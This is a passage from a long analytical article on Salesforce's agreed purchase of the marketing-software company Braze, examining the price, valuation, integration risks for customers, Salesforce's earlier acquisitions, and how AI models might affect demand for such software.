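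Salesforce has been buying other parts of the same system. In 2026 it agreed to buy Contentful, which stores the text and images companies use on their websites and apps. Salesforce said at the time that Contentful, Data 360 and Agentforce would let companies use AI to assemble personalised content for every channel. On 1 April it also completed its purchase of Qualified, whose AI agent talks to potential buyers on a company's website. Braze would add a way to message people after they have left the site.

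### Marketing Cloud's slow growth

Salesforce also had a commercial reason to buy Braze. Marketing had been among its weaker application businesses in recent quarters, according to EconoTimes, citing CNBC. Billy Fitzsimmons, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, said Marketing Cloud had slowed partly because Braze kept taking market share from it, 李 reports.

Outsiders cannot check this directly from Salesforce's accounts, because the company reports marketing in a category called Agentforce Apps, together with its sales, service and commerce software and the workplace chat service Slack. The category brought in $7.193 billion of subscription and support revenue from May to July 2026, up 8% after adjusting for exchange rates. A 3% rise or fall in marketing revenue would have made little difference to that figure.

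A rough calculation shows that Fitzsimmons's explanation is at least plausible. Braze's revenue in the same quarter was about $47 million higher than a year earlier. If Salesforce had won all of that increase, the whole Agentforce Apps category, which had revenue of about $6.7 billion a year earlier, would have grown only 0.7 percentage points faster. But if marketing makes up a fifth of the category, which is a guess, the same $47 million would have added about 3.5 points to marketing's growth, enough to worry executives.

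The true effect must be smaller, unless the customers who left had been paying Salesforce much more than they now pay Braze. Some of Braze's growth comes from existing customers, and its large customers as a group spent 12% more than a year before. Braze may also have won customers from Adobe and other competitors. Magnuson told investors that a global fast-food chain, an Asia-Pacific bank, a European retailer and an American online bank had recently switched to Braze from "legacy platforms", but he didn't name the companies or the products they replaced. Fitzsimmons's "part of" therefore seems about right, though nobody outside Salesforce can say how large that part is.

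### Why Salesforce chose to buy

Salesforce was already improving Marketing Cloud's event-driven journey builder and could have continued without buying Braze. Its executives said that a new version of Marketing Cloud includes AI agents and that customers are gradually moving to it, 李 reports. The deal suggests that Salesforce did not expect this work to win back consumer brands soon enough.

The best argument for buying Braze is that it would save Salesforce time. Braze has spent 15 years on its system and tested it on the most demanding customers, and it claims to deliver trillions of messages a year. Salesforce would need years to match that record even if its engineers wrote equally good software tomorrow, because a big retailer does not want to be the first to try a new messaging system during the Christmas season. Salesforce would also get Braze's sales team, which knows how to sell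 to such customers. Fluckinger (2026) reports in *Salesforce acquiert Braze pour aiguiser Marketing Cloud* that analysts understand the logic of using Braze's real-time technology to strengthen Marketing Cloud.

Another motive is to keep revenue from customers who leave Marketing Cloud for Braze, since they would still pay Salesforce once it owns Braze. That would be valuable even if real-time messaging turned out to matter less than both companies claim.

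How much Braze's technology can help Marketing Cloud depends on why customers left. If they wanted faster responses, building Braze's event stream into Marketing Cloud should help keep the rest. If they left because Braze was easier to use or had better support, a faster engine would not fix that, and Salesforce would do better to leave Braze mostly as it is. Interviews with the marketing teams that switched would help settle this, and Salesforce's own sales staff have presumably heard many of their reasons.

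Braze faced a similar choice in 2025. It was already developing its own AI agent, Project Catalyst, to personalise journeys, content and offers, but it still paid $325 million for OfferFit, which had a four-year head start and paying customers. Salesforce is now making the same bet by agreeing to pay about 17 times as much for Braze.

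## The dispute over the price

Salesforce's offer of $47.50 a share is well above Braze's price before the announcement, but 27% below what investors paid when the company listed in 2021. Salesforce's shareholders can point to the premium to argue that the price is too high, while Braze's can point to the 2021 listing price to argue that it is too low.

### How expensive is Braze?

The premium is the offer divided by the last price before the announcement, minus one:

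47.50 ÷ 30.04 − 1 = 0.58, or 58%

This understates how much extra Salesforce is paying for the business itself, because both prices include Braze's $414 million of cash and securities. The $5.66 billion figure implies 127.9 million shares. Based on that count, Braze's enterprise value the day before was about $3.43 billion, and the offer is 65% above that.

Investors compare companies of different sizes by their multiple, which is the price divided by a year's revenue or profit. Braze (2026) reported revenue of $227.2 million for May to July, or $909 million at an annual rate. Salesforce is paying about 6.2 times that amount. At Braze's share price the day before the announcement, the multiple was about 3.8.

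| Measure | Yearly amount | $5.66 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, latest quarter × 4 | $909 million | 6.2 |
| Revenue in fiscal 2028, if it grows 20% | $1,094 million | 5.2 |
| Adjusted gross profit, latest quarter × 4 | $623 million | 9.1 |
| Free cash flow, latest quarter × 4 | $87 million | 65 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service, such as computing and message delivery. Braze's adjusted gross profit, which excludes stock pay and some acquisition costs, is about 69 cents per dollar of revenue.

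### The case that Salesforce is paying too much

Braze still loses money under standard accounting rules, with an operating loss of $18.1 million for the quarter. Its adjusted operating profit was $22.0 million, mainly because the adjustment excludes $35.7 million of stock pay. Salesforce can't ignore that cost, since Braze's engineers will expect Salesforce stock or cash instead. Free cash flow also excludes stock pay. Subtracting it from the quarter's $21.7 million of free cash flow leaves minus $14 million, so even a multiple of 65 understates how expensive Braze is.

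Growth is also slowing. Revenue rose 26%, or 24% without OfferFit, and on the September call Braze forecast growth of about 20% for August to October (LSEG StreetEvents). David Hynes, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, asked why growth in contracted revenue due within a year had slowed. Magnuson answered that most renewals fall in other quarters and that OfferFit was now in the previous year's figures as well. Investors seem to have wanted more, as the stock fell 12.1% (StockStory, *Braze (NASDAQ:BRZE) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops 12.1%*, 2026) even though Braze had beaten analysts' revenue estimate by 3.1%. If Braze beats its August-to-October forecast by the same margin, growth will be about 24%.

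The premium looks most worrying in dollars, because an extra $17.46 on each of 127.9 million shares comes to $2.2 billion. If the stock market had priced Braze correctly, Salesforce has to create $2.2 billion of value that Braze could not have created alone. To earn 10% a year on that sum, Salesforce needs about $220 million of extra profit every year, almost a quarter of Braze's current revenue.

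Some of this could come from customers who would otherwise have left Marketing Cloud. But Salesforce's gross margin is about 78%, so it would have to retain about $285 million of revenue a year from these customers to produce $220 million of gross profit. Braze's total revenue is growing by only about $190 million a year. Salesforce would also need to cut costs or sell much more of Braze's software.

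### The case that Braze's shareholders are selling too cheaply

That argument assumes that $30.04 was a sensible price. Braze's shareholders can reply that Salesforce made its offer after a slump in software shares, when almost any premium would have looked generous.

Braze closed at $31.86 on 5 September 2025, according to Parameter (2025). By 12 June 2026 the shares had fallen to $21.66, a price given in BamSEC's *Plans of Reorganization, Merger, Acquisition or Similar*, a page from a database of company filings. They had risen to $25.60 by mid-September, according to InTickers' *Braze, Inc. (BRZE) Stock Analysis*, and reached $30.04 just before the deal.

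| Date | Braze share price | How $47.50 compares |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (listing price) | $65.00 | 27% lower |
| 5 September 2025 | $31.86 | 49% higher |
| 12 June 2026 | $21.66 | 119% higher |
| Mid-September 2026 | $25.60 | 86% higher |
| 19 October 2026 | $30.04 | 58% higher |

Braze's business grew during the slump, but investors paid less for each dollar of its revenue. From the May to July quarter of 2025 to the same quarter of 2026, revenue rose 26%, the operating loss fell by more than half, and the number of customers spending at least $500,000 a year rose from 282 to 361. Existing customers as a group spent 10% more than a year earlier, and Braze had $1.09 billion of future revenue under contracts that customers cannot cancel.

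Braze's revenue per share rose 21% during the year, less than its total revenue did, because the company issued new shares. If investors had still valued each dollar of revenue as they did on 5 September 2025, the shares would have been worth roughly 1.21 times that day's price of $31.86, or about $38.60. The offer is 23% above that, an unremarkable premium for a takeover.

However, the starting date favors the sellers, because Braze's shares had jumped 15% that day on good results. Starting from the previous day's price of about $27.66 gives $33.50 instead of $38.60, and a premium of 42%.

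Braze's board also seems to have thought the shares were cheap. In August the company finished buying back about 2.1 million of them for $50 million, or roughly $24 each, half of what Salesforce is now offering.

The 2021 listing price of $65 is a much weaker argument, even though the shares traded above $90 soon afterwards. Braze's revenue for that whole financial year was about $238 million, not much more than it now takes in a single quarter, so investors at the listing price were paying more than 20 times revenue. Many software companies had similar multiples then, when interest rates were close to zero. Investors who bought at the listing price have lost money, but their loss doesn't show that the shares are worth that much today.

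A shareholder who votes no also needs a reason to expect more than $47.50 fairly soon. If the deal failed and the shares returned to $30.04, they would have to rise 15% a year for more than three years to reach the offer price. Even the website InTickers, which rated Braze fairly well in September, valued the shares at only $35.14, and that was already 37% above the market price at the time. This is a single estimate, however, and deserves little weight.

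The sellers' stronger complaint is that Salesforce could have paid more. If Braze were worth $40 a share on its own and $60 to Salesforce, which can cut duplicate costs and protect Marketing Cloud, any price in between would benefit both companies' shareholders. The dispute would be over how to split the $20. Braze's board unanimously accepted $47.50. Other companies could still bid, but the shares never closed above $46.64 in the month after the announcement, according to Earnings Feed, so investors were not counting on a better offer.

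### Comparisons with other companies

Klaviyo and HubSpot are the obvious listed companies to compare with Braze. The comparison has to use their share prices from 19 October, because both rose on news of the deal. It should also use Braze's multiple of 3.8 times revenue, since the 6.2 in Salesforce's offer includes a premium for control. If the two companies were trading well above 3.8 times revenue and growing no faster than Braze, investors had discounted Braze in particular, and its shareholders have a stronger case. If they were trading at 3.8 times revenue or less, Salesforce's shareholders have the stronger case.

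Braze deserves a somewhat lower revenue multiple than a competitor with a higher gross margin, because it keeps less of each dollar of revenue as gross profit. For example, a hypothetical competitor with a gross margin of 75% that trades at 4.5 times revenue would trade at 6.0 times gross profit. Braze's price was 16% lower than that as a multiple of revenue, but only 8% lower as a multiple of gross profit, at 5.5 times.

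Another comparison is Salesforce's purchase of Informatica. In 2025, Salesforce agreed to pay about $8 billion for the Informatica shares it did not already own. Informatica contributed $470 million in revenue in the latest quarter, or $1.88 billion at an annual rate, so Salesforce paid about 4.3 times Informatica's current revenue. The actual multiple was higher, because the $8 billion excludes Informatica's debt and Informatica's revenue was lower when Salesforce signed the deal.

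Braze costs more per dollar of revenue than Informatica but is growing much faster. Informatica's revenue grew about 3% in 2024. At that rate, its purchase price would go from 4.3 times annual revenue to 3.9 times after three years. If Braze keeps growing at 20% a year, its multiple would fall from 6.2 to 3.6 in three years, making it the cheaper purchase on that measure by 2030.

### What the deal costs Salesforce

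Washington told analysts that Salesforce will not need to borrow for the purchase, 李 reports. Salesforce will also not issue shares to pay for Braze, apart from the stock units that replace Braze employees' unvested awards. The roughly $5.4 billion in cash due at closing could instead earn $216 million a year at 4% interest, or Salesforce could use it to buy back its own shares.

Salesforce can clearly afford Braze, since its free cash flow in fiscal 2025 was about $12.4 billion. But it has committed roughly a year's cash flow to four companies: Braze, Contentful ($1.5 billion), Fin ($3.6 billion) and Cresta ($2.7 billion).

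According to EconoTimes, Salesforce told investors to expect faster growth and lower near-term profitability. Salesforce left its fiscal 2030 financial framework unchanged "at this time", which gives it room to revise it after closing.

The deal should have little effect on Salesforce's margins because Braze is small. Adding Braze's $0.9 billion of revenue at a 69% gross margin to Salesforce's $46.3 billion at 78% gives a combined gross margin of about 77.8%. Salesforce's operating margin was 22.8% in its latest quarter, Xinhua reports, and Braze's was minus 8.0% in the quarter before. Combining those two quarters gives 22.2%. The reported margin would fall further because Salesforce will have to expense the cost of Braze's technology and customer contracts over several years.

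Salesforce may find the gross margin gap hard to close. Braze told investors that its margin fell from 69.3% to 68.6% over the year mainly because customers sent more messages through premium channels and because it added staff to support Decisioning Studio. Premium channels include text messages, for which Braze pays phone networks. A bigger company might negotiate lower fees, but it would still have to pay them. Even closing the whole gap would bring in only about $82 million a year, well short of the $220 million needed to earn 10% on the premium.

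The boost to growth would also fade. Braze would add about two percentage points to Salesforce's revenue growth in its first full year because its sales would be new to Salesforce's accounts. After that, Braze would raise Salesforce's growth rate only if it grew faster than the rest of the company. If Braze grew 20% and the rest of Salesforce 9%, Braze would add about 0.2 points a year.

### The December results

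Salesforce's revenue rose 13% in the August to October quarter, but it would have risen only 8% or 9% without its earlier acquisition of Informatica. Salesforce completed that purchase in November 2025, so the lift to growth largely disappears in the current quarter, which probably explains much of the slowdown in its forecast.

| | Salesforce | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $11.63 billion | $11.47 billion |
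| Third-quarter adjusted earnings per share | $4.14 | $3.44 |
| Third-quarter free cash flow | $1.47 billion | $1.94 billion |
| Fourth-quarter revenue forecast | $12.14 to $12.29 billion | $12.34 billion |
| Fourth-quarter earnings forecast per share | $3.39 to $3.41 | $3.55 |

Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December, which Wheatley attributes to the weak forecast. Free cash flow was also 33% lower than a year earlier. Salesforce expects contracted revenue due within a year to grow 9% in the current quarter, but analysts had hoped for 11%.

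Braze is not to blame for the fall, because the fourth-quarter forecast does not include it and Salesforce has not yet paid for the shares. But the results do make the purchase harder to defend. With its own growth slipping below 10%, Salesforce has more reason to buy growth, and shareholders are more justified in asking whether it is overpaying.

### What would justify the price?

A simple calculation shows what Braze would have to become. It assumes that:

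- Salesforce wants to earn 10% a year on $5.66 billion;
- after five years, Braze is worth 20 times its yearly free cash flow, counting stock pay as a cost;
- revenue starts from $911.5 million, the midpoint of Braze's forecast for fiscal 2027;
- the cash Braze produces in the meantime is small enough to ignore.

Braze would then have to be worth $5.66 billion × 1.10⁵, or about $9.1 billion, after five years. Dividing that by 20 gives the free cash flow it would need, $456 million a year. The growth this requires depends on how much of its revenue Braze can turn into cash.

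| Free cash flow margin in year five | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.28 billion | 20% |
| 25% | $1.82 billion | 15% |
| 30% | $1.52 billion | 11% |

The growth in the middle row looks achievable. Revenue would double if it grew 20% in the first year, then 18%, 15%, 12% and 10%, which is a fairly normal slowdown for a software company.

The hard part is improving the margin. With stock pay counted as an expense, Braze's free cash flow margin was about minus 6% in the latest quarter, so it would have to rise by about 31 points. Braze spends 41% of its revenue on sales and marketing, 20% on research and development and 14% on administration. Salesforce already has lawyers, accountants and a large sales force. If it cut Braze's administration to 5% of revenue and its sales and marketing to 25%, the margin would rise by 25 points. Most of the remaining six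 could come from higher prices, lower computing costs or customers paying in advance.

Braze would struggle to make those savings alone, which is why $47.50 makes more sense for Salesforce than for an ordinary investor. But deep cuts to the sales team could slow the growth that the calculation relies on. The growth needed also depends on the final valuation. If Braze were worth only 15 times its free cash flow after five years, it would need to grow 22% a year at a 25% margin, up from 15%.

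On these assumptions, the price is high but defensible. To justify it, Salesforce must cut a large part of Braze's costs while keeping Braze growing at a healthy rate, and it has little room to fail at either.

### The evidence still to come

Braze is due to report its August to October results on 8 December 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Braze Earnings on December 8* (2026) says analysts expect revenue of $229.88 million, which is within Braze's own forecast of $229 million to $230 million. The shares should stay near $47.50 as long as investors expect the deal to close, although the article predicts that Braze's new forecast will drive the share price, as it normally would. The results matter more as a test of the deal price, because revenue of around $236 million would mean that growth had barely slowed.

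The proxy statement for the shareholder vote should be more informative. Useful details to look for include how the bank that gives an opinion on the price is paid, since banks often receive most of their fee only if the deal closes, and any sign that Salesforce raised its offer during negotiations.

Management's forecasts may be the most useful part, although a board that wants to sell has some reason to prefer cautious ones. If Braze's managers expected revenue to grow 20% a year for five years with wide profit margins, Braze's shareholders could fairly ask why the board accepted $47.50 a share. If the managers expected 12%, Salesforce's shareholders would have more reason to worry about overpaying.

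## Whether Salesforce can combine the products and keep Braze's customers

The price makes sense only if Salesforce can cut Braze's costs without driving away its customers. It would have to do this while selling consumer brands both Braze and its own existing software, which each handle email, mobile messages and WhatsApp. Fluckinger reports that analysts see integration, and any migration of customers from one product to the other, as the main test of the deal.

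### Why sceptics expect trouble

Salesforce is already moving Marketing Cloud users to Marketing Cloud Next, a newer version it introduced in 2025. The Braze deal gives consumer brands planning that move a good reason to stop, because they would have to move twice if Salesforce later makes Braze its main product for them. Companies about to sign with Braze might also wait to see what happens. The purchase could therefore slow sales of both products well before it closes.

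Some of Braze's customers chose it after leaving Salesforce or ruling it out. Braze courted such buyers. In February 2026, eight months before the deal, Braze (2026) published a comparison of its product with Salesforce's Marketing Cloud, including a section on Marketing Cloud's limitations. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agrees to buy Braze for $5.66bn in cash*, notes that Salesforce would own two of the three leaders in the marketing software ranking by Gartner, a research firm that many large companies consult before they buy. That would leave one leader for customers who want to avoid Salesforce.

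How many customers would leave depends on why they picked Braze. Brands that preferred the product have no reason to go as long as it stays good, but those that chose Braze because they were unhappy with Salesforce's prices or support may leave even if the product never changes. Braze's gains against Marketing Cloud show that some brands preferred its product, but they give little indication of how many were unhappy with Salesforce.

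Forrester's *Total Economic Impact* study of Braze offers the best available clue about whether customers will stay. Forrester interviewed six people who had used Braze for an average of 5.3 years, and they described their previous marketing tools as clunky, limited or both. They complained about the products, not their owners, which is mildly reassuring for Salesforce. But software vendors usually pay for such studies, and six long-standing users are not a representative sample of Braze's 2,770 customers.

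### Magnuson's assurances

Bill Magnuson, Braze's chief executive, has told customers that "we'll continue building as Braze" and that Salesforce's platform will help the company "innovate faster", Deutscher reports. He also promised to keep investing in Braze's customers and partners. Salesforce has the money to do that, and it could add engineers to projects that Braze could not afford alone.

The promise is vague, though. Magnuson did not say how long Braze would stay a separate product or who would set its prices. He also has an interest in calming customers before the deal closes, and afterwards he will answer to Salesforce's executives. Robin Washington, Salesforce's finance and operations chief, has said that Salesforce will integrate the businesses after closing to make them more efficient, according to 李.

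The two statements can both be true. A retailer will notice if the support engineer who knows its account leaves, but not if Salesforce merges the payroll departments. But Braze spends far more on sales and marketing than on administration, so some of the savings needed to justify the price have to come from people who deal with customers.

Salesforce's treatment of Slack, which it bought for $27.7 billion in 2021, is a partial precedent. Salesforce still sells Slack under its own name, but Stewart Butterfield, Slack's co-founder and chief executive, left about 18 months after the purchase. If Braze follows the same pattern, it will keep its name, but the person who made the promise will leave.

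The merger contract gives some staff a reason to stay, since they will lose their unvested stock units if they leave early. This incentive is probably strongest for engineers who joined recently and have yet to earn most of their awards. It is weaker for founders and early employees, who know why the system works the way it does but hold mostly vested shares and will receive cash for them at closing.

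### One retailer combines the two products

Some companies already use both products, and Braze said in its February comparison that this was possible. Suppose an American homeware chain emails a weekly newsletter to 5 million people from Marketing Cloud and uses Braze to message the 2 million people who have its app. In 2028 it decides to send everything from Braze.

The chain must first decide what each product will do. Makhana Mornings lists the practical questions: where customer profiles are stored, which system picks the next message, who approves the content, and how consent and campaign results move between systems. Suppose the chain keeps its combined customer records in Data 360, runs its help desk on Salesforce's service software, and sends all its marketing messages through Braze.

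The chain then has to work out which newsletter readers are also app users. Marketing Cloud might identify a shopper by email address and Braze by loyalty number. Matching on exact email addresses links 1.4 million of the 2 million app users to a newsletter record. Many of the other 600,000 probably also get the newsletter, but at a different address. If the chain leaves them unmatched, a customer who buys through the app every week could get an email meant for people who have stopped buying.

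A looser rule that matches on surname and home address might link another 400,000 people. If it is wrong 2% of the time, it will merge 8,000 people with somebody else, often a relative. If a man's record is merged with his wife's, the shop may email her to ask for a review of the birthday present he ordered for her. The chain can make fewer wrong merges only by missing more real matches, or vice versa, unless it asks shoppers to log in and confirm who they are.

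Mistakes with consent records can cost the most. Suppose the chain used to send texts from Marketing Cloud, and 3,000 people replied STOP. If the chain doesn't transfer that list to Braze, its next text promotion will go to all of them. American law can entitle a person to $500 for an unlawful marketing text, so a single promotion could expose the chain to claims of $1.5 million. Some records will also conflict. A shopper may have unsubscribed from the newsletter in 2025 and then ticked a box for offers in the app in 2026. The chain needs the date and wording of each choice to know what she agreed to. If it has lost them, it should assume she did not consent.

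Staff then have to rebuild and test each journey, because Braze's Canvas and Marketing Cloud's Journey Builder handle waits and forks differently, and their emails use different scripting languages for details such as the shopper's name. At three days each, 60 journeys would take one person 180 working days, or two people about four months. BrazeAI's campaign builder may shorten that, but someone still has to check the results.

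Some shoppers will be partway through a journey on the day of the switch. A man who bought a mattress in March may be due a reminder to turn it in September. If the chain shuts down the old journey in June, he won't get the reminder, and if it restarts him in Braze, he'll get the welcome messages twice. Companies usually avoid this by letting old journeys finish in Marketing Cloud while new buyers enter the Braze versions.

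The chain also has to protect its reputation as a sender. Gmail and other mailbox providers use a sender's past behaviour to decide whether its email reaches the inbox, and part of that history is tied to the servers that send it. Braze's servers have never sent this newsletter, so the chain should start with perhaps 50,000 of its keenest readers and double the number every three days, reaching 5 million in three weeks. If it sends all 5 million on the first day, a week before Black Friday, much of the mail could land in spam folders during its busiest month.

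Even if all of this goes well, the chain will be messaging the same people through both products for several months. It limits marketing messages to four per shopper per week, but a shopper could get eight if each product counts only its own messages. The chain needs one shared count, which Salesforce, as the owner of both products, could provide through Data 360 more easily than Braze could as an outside company.

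None of these steps is new, and a careful team could probably finish in under a year. But the work is about the same whether the chain moves to Braze or to Adobe. If Salesforce forced customers to migrate, each would have a reason to look at competitors first, because it would have to do the work anyway. Salesforce's safest course is to leave Braze's customers where they are and let Marketing Cloud's users move if they want to. That means paying two engineering teams for years, which reduces the savings.

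### Salesforce's record with earlier purchases

ExactTarget is the closest precedent, because it became the core of Marketing Cloud. Salesforce bought it for about $2.5 billion in 2013 and promised a single marketing platform for email, mobile, social media and the web. ExactTarget's revenue was about $292 million in 2012, and Salesforce reported Marketing Cloud revenue of about $505 million in fiscal 2015 and $654 million in fiscal 2016. Those totals include smaller marketing companies that Salesforce owned, so they overstate ExactTarget's growth, but customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers.

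Combining the technology took much longer. For years, customers needed a connector to pass records between ExactTarget's system and Salesforce's main one. Marketing Cloud Next, which runs on the main system, arrived 12 years after the purchase. That delay may partly explain why Braze won so many customers. ExactTarget's chief executive, Scott Dorsey, left about a year after the deal closed.

Salesforce stopped making large purchases in early 2023 under pressure from activist investors, who buy shares to demand changes, 李 reports. It also dissolved its board's committee on acquisitions and cut about a tenth of its staff. Its operating margin rose from 3% in fiscal 2023 to 14% the next year, and Xinhua puts it at 22.8% in the latest quarter. This shows that Salesforce can cut costs, but the same investors could return if the margin slips, and Braze might then lose its own departments.

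Informatica, the first big purchase after the pause, has gone fairly well so far. When Salesforce announced the deal in 2025, it promised to build Informatica's technology into its own products quickly while still supporting Informatica's products as a separate line. The deal closed in November 2025, more than two months before the early fiscal 2027 date Salesforce had expected. Informatica contributed $470 million of revenue in the latest quarter, 15% more than its 2024 quarterly average of about $410 million. That increase, over roughly two years, is faster than its 3% growth in 2024, although the timing of big contracts can make software revenue jump between quarters.

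Salesforce also promised that Informatica would raise Salesforce's adjusted operating margin, earnings per share and free cash flow from the second year after closing. That year began on 18 November 2026, so the December results could not show whether Informatica had done so. The first full quarter of that year ends in April 2027, by which time Salesforce may already own Braze.

Informatica is also an easier case than Braze. Forrester's *Salesforce Accelerates Its Path To Agentic AI* describes Informatica as filling a gap in Salesforce's data management. So few customers had to wonder which of two competing products Salesforce would keep.

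Fin raises that question more directly, since its AI agent and Agentforce both answer customer service requests. When Salesforce announced the purchase in June, it planned to divide the two products largely by type of customer. Fin would serve small businesses, and some larger ones, that want to start quickly, while Agentforce would serve those that need more customization. The same split would not work well for Braze, because Braze and Marketing Cloud both sell to large consumer brands. Salesforce completed the Fin purchase on schedule, but it is too soon to judge the result. It will be useful to check in late 2027 whether Fin still has the 30,000 customers it had when Salesforce announced the deal.

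Braze's customers may want to watch how Salesforce handles Contentful. Salesforce promised to build Contentful into its own applications while keeping it "composable", meaning that customers can still connect it to other companies' software. Many Braze customers depend on the same freedom because they feed Braze data from systems that compete with Salesforce's. Salesforce announced the Contentful deal on 1 June and expected to complete it by the end of October, so even if it closed on time, there would be only a few months of evidence. If Contentful's connections to Adobe's products start to lag behind its connections to Salesforce's, Braze's customers can expect something similar.

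Salesforce's record suggests that it is good at closing deals and selling what it buys, but its one comparable marketing purchase took more than a decade to integrate. Braze was quicker with OfferFit, whose decision engine was running inside Braze's platform by September 2025, about three months after the purchase was completed. But OfferFit was small, already worked alongside Braze, and did not duplicate Braze's main product.

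### How investors and rivals have reacted

Salesforce's shares fell 2% on the morning of the announcement, while those of Braze's competitor Klaviyo rose 11%, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce gets a chilly investor response to a $6 billion deal* (2026). HubSpot's shares also rose. The large premium for Braze may have made investors think other marketing software companies were worth more, or might be bought next. Investors may also have expected Klaviyo to pick up unhappy Braze customers, but that would not easily explain HubSpot's rise, because its mostly smaller clients would rarely choose Braze.

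Competitors have good reason to approach Braze's customers during the wait. Even before the deal, SAS, a data analysis company that also sells marketing software, had a sales page aimed at Braze's market. On it, SAS tells large brands that they can rely on its software when "CRM‑centric platforms begin to strain". That was an odd argument to use against Braze, which has never been a CRM company, but it will fit better once Braze belongs to Salesforce, which is one.

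### What would show success or failure

The most useful single figure is net retention, which is what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then. Braze's was 110% in the May to July quarter. Net retention can stay high even when customers leave, if those who remain spend more. If 100 customers paid $1 million each last year, and six leave while the other 94 now pay $1.17 million each, net retention is still about 110%. Investors therefore also need to know how many customers leave.

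The marks in this table are rough judgements, not company targets.

| Measure | Before the deal | Good sign a year after closing | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net retention | 110% | 108% or more | Below 100% |
| All customers | About 2,770 | 2,900 or more | Below 2,600 |
| Customers spending at least $500,000 a year | 361 | More than 400 | Below 361 |
| Revenue under contract | $1.09 billion | Growing at least as fast as revenue | Falling, or shifting to shorter contracts |
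| Leadership | Magnuson and co-founder Jon Hyman | Both still at Braze | Both gone, followed by senior engineers |

Revenue will be slow to fall if customers decide to leave. One that decides in February 2027 may have a contract until 2028 and will keep paying until then. Contracted revenue should fall sooner, because the customer will not sign a renewal.

Losing customers would also make the price harder to justify. On the earlier assumptions, with a 25% cash margin, Braze has to grow about 15% a year for five years. If customers providing a tenth of its revenue left soon after closing, the remaining business would have to grow 17% a year to reach the same size. If they provided a fifth, it would have to grow 20% a year.

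Outsiders may not get these numbers for long. Braze's results on 8 December cover a quarter that ended 11 days after the announcement, too soon for much of a reaction. The following quarter's results will show much more, but Braze would normally publish them in March 2027 and may never do so if the deal closes first. After the deal closes, Salesforce will decide what to disclose. It could give a revenue figure for Braze, as it does for Informatica, or include Braze in Agentforce Apps, as it does Marketing Cloud.

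The product plan will be easier to see. Antitrust law allows the companies to prepare before closing but forbids them to merge their operations or coordinate their sales, so the lack of a plan in December 2026 is not a bad sign in itself. It would be a bad sign if Salesforce had still not announced one six months after closing. A good plan would specify which product Salesforce will sell to new consumer brands and how long it will support the other one.

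An early, modest sign of progress would be an official integration between Braze and Salesforce's sales software. According to TrustRadius' *What is Braze?*, Braze users can already create and update sales leads there through an integration submitted by the user community. If Salesforce can't replace that with a supported version in the first year, customers should doubt any timetable for the harder work.

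Customers with contracts to renew before then have some bargaining power. Makhana Mornings advises them to ask for product availability, support responsibilities and contract terms in writing before they plan a switch. The homeware chain could, for example, ask Braze for a two-year renewal at a fixed price, with the right to leave early if Salesforce announces an end date for the product.

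## Whether AI makes marketing software more or less valuable

A brand that renews with Braze for two years assumes it will still need the software in 2028. Pessimists doubt it will, because they expect general AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to write, target and run campaigns. Specialists like Braze would then lose customers or at least have to cut prices. Optimists answer that a model can't run a campaign without live customer data, permission to contact people, a way to deliver messages and records of what worked before, and that companies like Braze have all of these.

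Marc Benioff is among the optimists. In December 2025 he dismissed as a "false narrative" the idea that large language models had put Salesforce's core business in jeopardy, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. Salesforce has since agreed to pay $5.66 billion for Braze, which needs to grow about 15% a year for five years to justify that price.

### How AI could take business from Braze

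Brands are more likely to have their developers build a replacement for Braze with AI coding tools than to cancel it and ask a chatbot to email their customers, which few would do. Marketing staff might also start using Braze through ChatGPT or Claude and rarely open it directly, which would make it easier to replace and harder to charge for.

Salesforce is already helping people work that way. On 2 December it introduced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets ChatGPT use a company's sales and marketing data from Salesforce. Wheatley reports that the plugin also connects to Dots, OpenAI's autonomous agents, and that Salesforce had already built similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, argued that the permissions, workflows and controls a company has already set up "carry through" to the chatbot.

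Motamedi has a point, because no company wants a chatbot that lets a new employee download every customer's phone number, and Salesforce already has rules that prevent this. But the plugin also gives OpenAI daily contact with Salesforce's users. If they depend on ChatGPT and stop noticing which database it uses, Salesforce will find it harder to raise prices.

AI also threatens Salesforce's practice of charging per seat. If an AI agent lets four people do the work of ten, the client needs six fewer seats. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* reports that software firms are therefore moving towards fees based on use and results, and presents Salesforce as an example of how complicated the change can be. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) says Salesforce keeps adding pricing models, which risks annoying customers that use AI from several suppliers.

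Braze is less exposed to this problem because it charges mainly by how many consumers a brand reaches and how many messages it sends. A client that halves its marketing team still pays about the same. AI could increase the bill by making extra campaigns easy to produce, although software that chose messages better might get the same sales from fewer of them.

### One campaign, task by task

Suppose a pet food company has 400,000 customers who have not ordered for 60 days, and it wants them back.

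**Choosing the audience.** Given the order history, a general model can write the database query and find these customers in minutes. It might also pick out the 30,000 who last bought puppy food and now have adult dogs. But the list starts to go out of date immediately, so the model needs a live feed of orders and a record of who has unsubscribed. The company's staff may also want to make the final choice. Jon Hyman, Braze's co-founder and technology chief, told Mills in *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing* that decisions about "purpose, identity and risk should stay with the marketer".

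A model can write marketing copy alone, apart from the final approval. Hyman warns that campaigns will start to look alike because "everyone now has the same models and the same tools". He was advising marketers, but the warning also applies to Braze, which will struggle to charge much for a writing tool if its competitors can build the same one on the same model.

A model can estimate that a 12-kilogram bag of dog food lasts a large dog about a month, but it needs records of past responses and further experiments to work out that a particular owner only opens messages on the 7:40 train. In September 2026 Braze announced Decisioning Studio Go, a self-service tool that lets marketing teams set an AI agent to test message versions, delivery times and frequency. Braze told customers that one agent can test more than a billion combinations at once. At a company with 400,000 customers, almost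 none of those combinations would ever reach anyone, so the figure measures how many options the agent has, not how much evidence there is about them.

**Sending.** A model can't put a notification on a phone by itself, but it can use a delivery service, and basic delivery is cheap. Amazon's email service charges about 10 cents per thousand messages, so one email to all 400,000 customers would cost around $40. The pet food company pays Braze mostly to manage delivery, such as by respecting opt-outs, limiting how often one person hears from the company and staying online on Black Friday.

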